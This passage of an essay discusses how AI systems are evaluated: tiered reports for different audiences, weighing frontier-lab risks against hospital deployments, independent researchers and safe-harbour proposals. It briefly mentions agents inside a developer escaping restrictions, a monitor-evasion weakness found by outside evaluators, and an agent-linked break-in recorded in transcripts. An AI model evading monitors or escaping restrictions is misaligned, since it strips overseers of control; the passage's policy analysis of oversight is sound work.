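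Most organisations face more ordinary decisions about AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. The same model may draft emails in one department and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a particular version of a system in a particular use, because a model that works well in one setting may fail in another.

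Such an evaluation needs information from two places. The developer has what Kalkar and colleagues call upstream information, such as how it trained and tested the model. The organisation that uses the model has downstream information, such as complaints and records of when staff overruled it, although often nobody collects this. For example, when Michigan's auditor general audited software that the state's unemployment agency had bought, the agency relied on an outside developer for data and failed to supply credible, complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore require developers to share upstream information with evaluators who examine their customers' systems.

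Their answer to the conflict between openness and secrecy is to give each audience a different report.

| Report | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Full findings, including confidential information | The company and the body that licenses evaluators, plus the relevant regulator or court if the company has to correct something |
| Findings relevant to a dispute | Arbitrators and expert panels |
| Findings relevant to a particular use | The developer and the organisation using its system, without each other's secrets |
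| Anonymous patterns across many evaluations | Policymakers and the bodies that set standards or certify evaluators |
| A short statement of what the evaluation covered, the result and its limits | The public |

Under this scheme, a hospital could learn how often a model misread its patients' notes without learning how the developer trained it. Regulators and standard-setters would also see when the same fault kept appearing at different companies, a pattern the companies themselves might not know about.

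The public might get less information than it does now. Apollo plans to publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, while the public statement only has to give an evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. Such a statement is useful to someone choosing a product, but less useful to an academic who suspects that the evaluator used a poor method, unless it gives enough detail to check the method.

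### The case for catastrophes first

There are good arguments for the priorities that Kalkar and colleagues criticise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives three reasons to start with the risks from developers' own use of AI. Those risks are severe and can appear without warning, the early pilots showed that outsiders can study them, and evaluators can hardly examine them without working inside the company. A hospital, for example, can at least test the tool it has bought, but has no way to test whether the agents inside OpenAI are escaping their restrictions.

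The shortage of evaluators makes the choice harder. Suppose a team could spend a year at a developer and cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $10 million, or spend it at a hospital and prevent $2 million of harm. The developer should come first. But if 500 hospitals used the same tool and a tenth of the benefit carried over to each, the hospital work would be worth about $100 million and should come first instead. The choice therefore depends partly on how well findings transfer between settings, and Kalkar and colleagues warn against assuming that they will transfer.

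The two kinds of work also need different people. A specialist in how models deceive their testers may know little about hospitals, and a nurse who could spot dangerous advice probably can't analyse a training run. Governments could therefore fund both without either losing many staff to the other, although both would still draw on limited public money.

Secrecy is easiest to defend when publication would cause harm. A public report should not include exact instructions for getting a model's help with a biological weapon, or a method of evading a monitor that is still vulnerable to it. Delaying publication would usually be enough for the monitor's flaws. Once OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found, and someone had confirmed the fixes, there would be less reason to withhold the details. The biological findings might have to stay secret indefinitely.

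*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Developers would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and evaluators would state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Developers would also have to publish a plan for acting on the recommendations. This would give readers some evidence of whether the evaluation had changed anything, even if they could not see all of the findings.

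### Evaluators with no contract

Academics, journalists and civil society groups often evaluate AI systems without any agreement with the developer. The developer doesn't approve their staff or edit their drafts, and they can study harms it would rather ignore. They can also bring a different outlook from that of specialist evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn that many specialists share social circles and ideas about risk with developers' employees, which could give both groups the same blind spots.

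Organisations that are independent of developers can still have conflicts of interest. Mother Jones has criticised OpenAI's agreements, and it discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. Readers can take the lawsuit into account and still check the criticism against the terms that the evaluators have published.

The main weakness of these evaluators is that they usually have access only to the product any customer can use, which is inadequate for many rigorous audits. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions looks much like a criminal doing the same thing, and probably breaks the terms of service.

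Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for such work in 2024. Developers would promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing AI systems in good faith and reporting problems responsibly. If developers decided who was acting in good faith, they could exclude their critics, so an independent reviewer would be better. A law could offer firmer protection than a promise, because a company can change its terms of service at any time.

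A safe harbour protects researchers but doesn't give them any new information. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from large online platforms. They must show that the request is necessary and proportionate to their research, and a platform that objects can propose other data that would serve the purpose. A similar rule for AI could give academics records of how people use a chatbot, which would help them study harms such as bad medical advice.

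Neither measure would have allowed an academic to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the evidence was in agents' transcripts on OpenAI's machines, and even METR and Redwood got a more complete set only on the last of their three visits.
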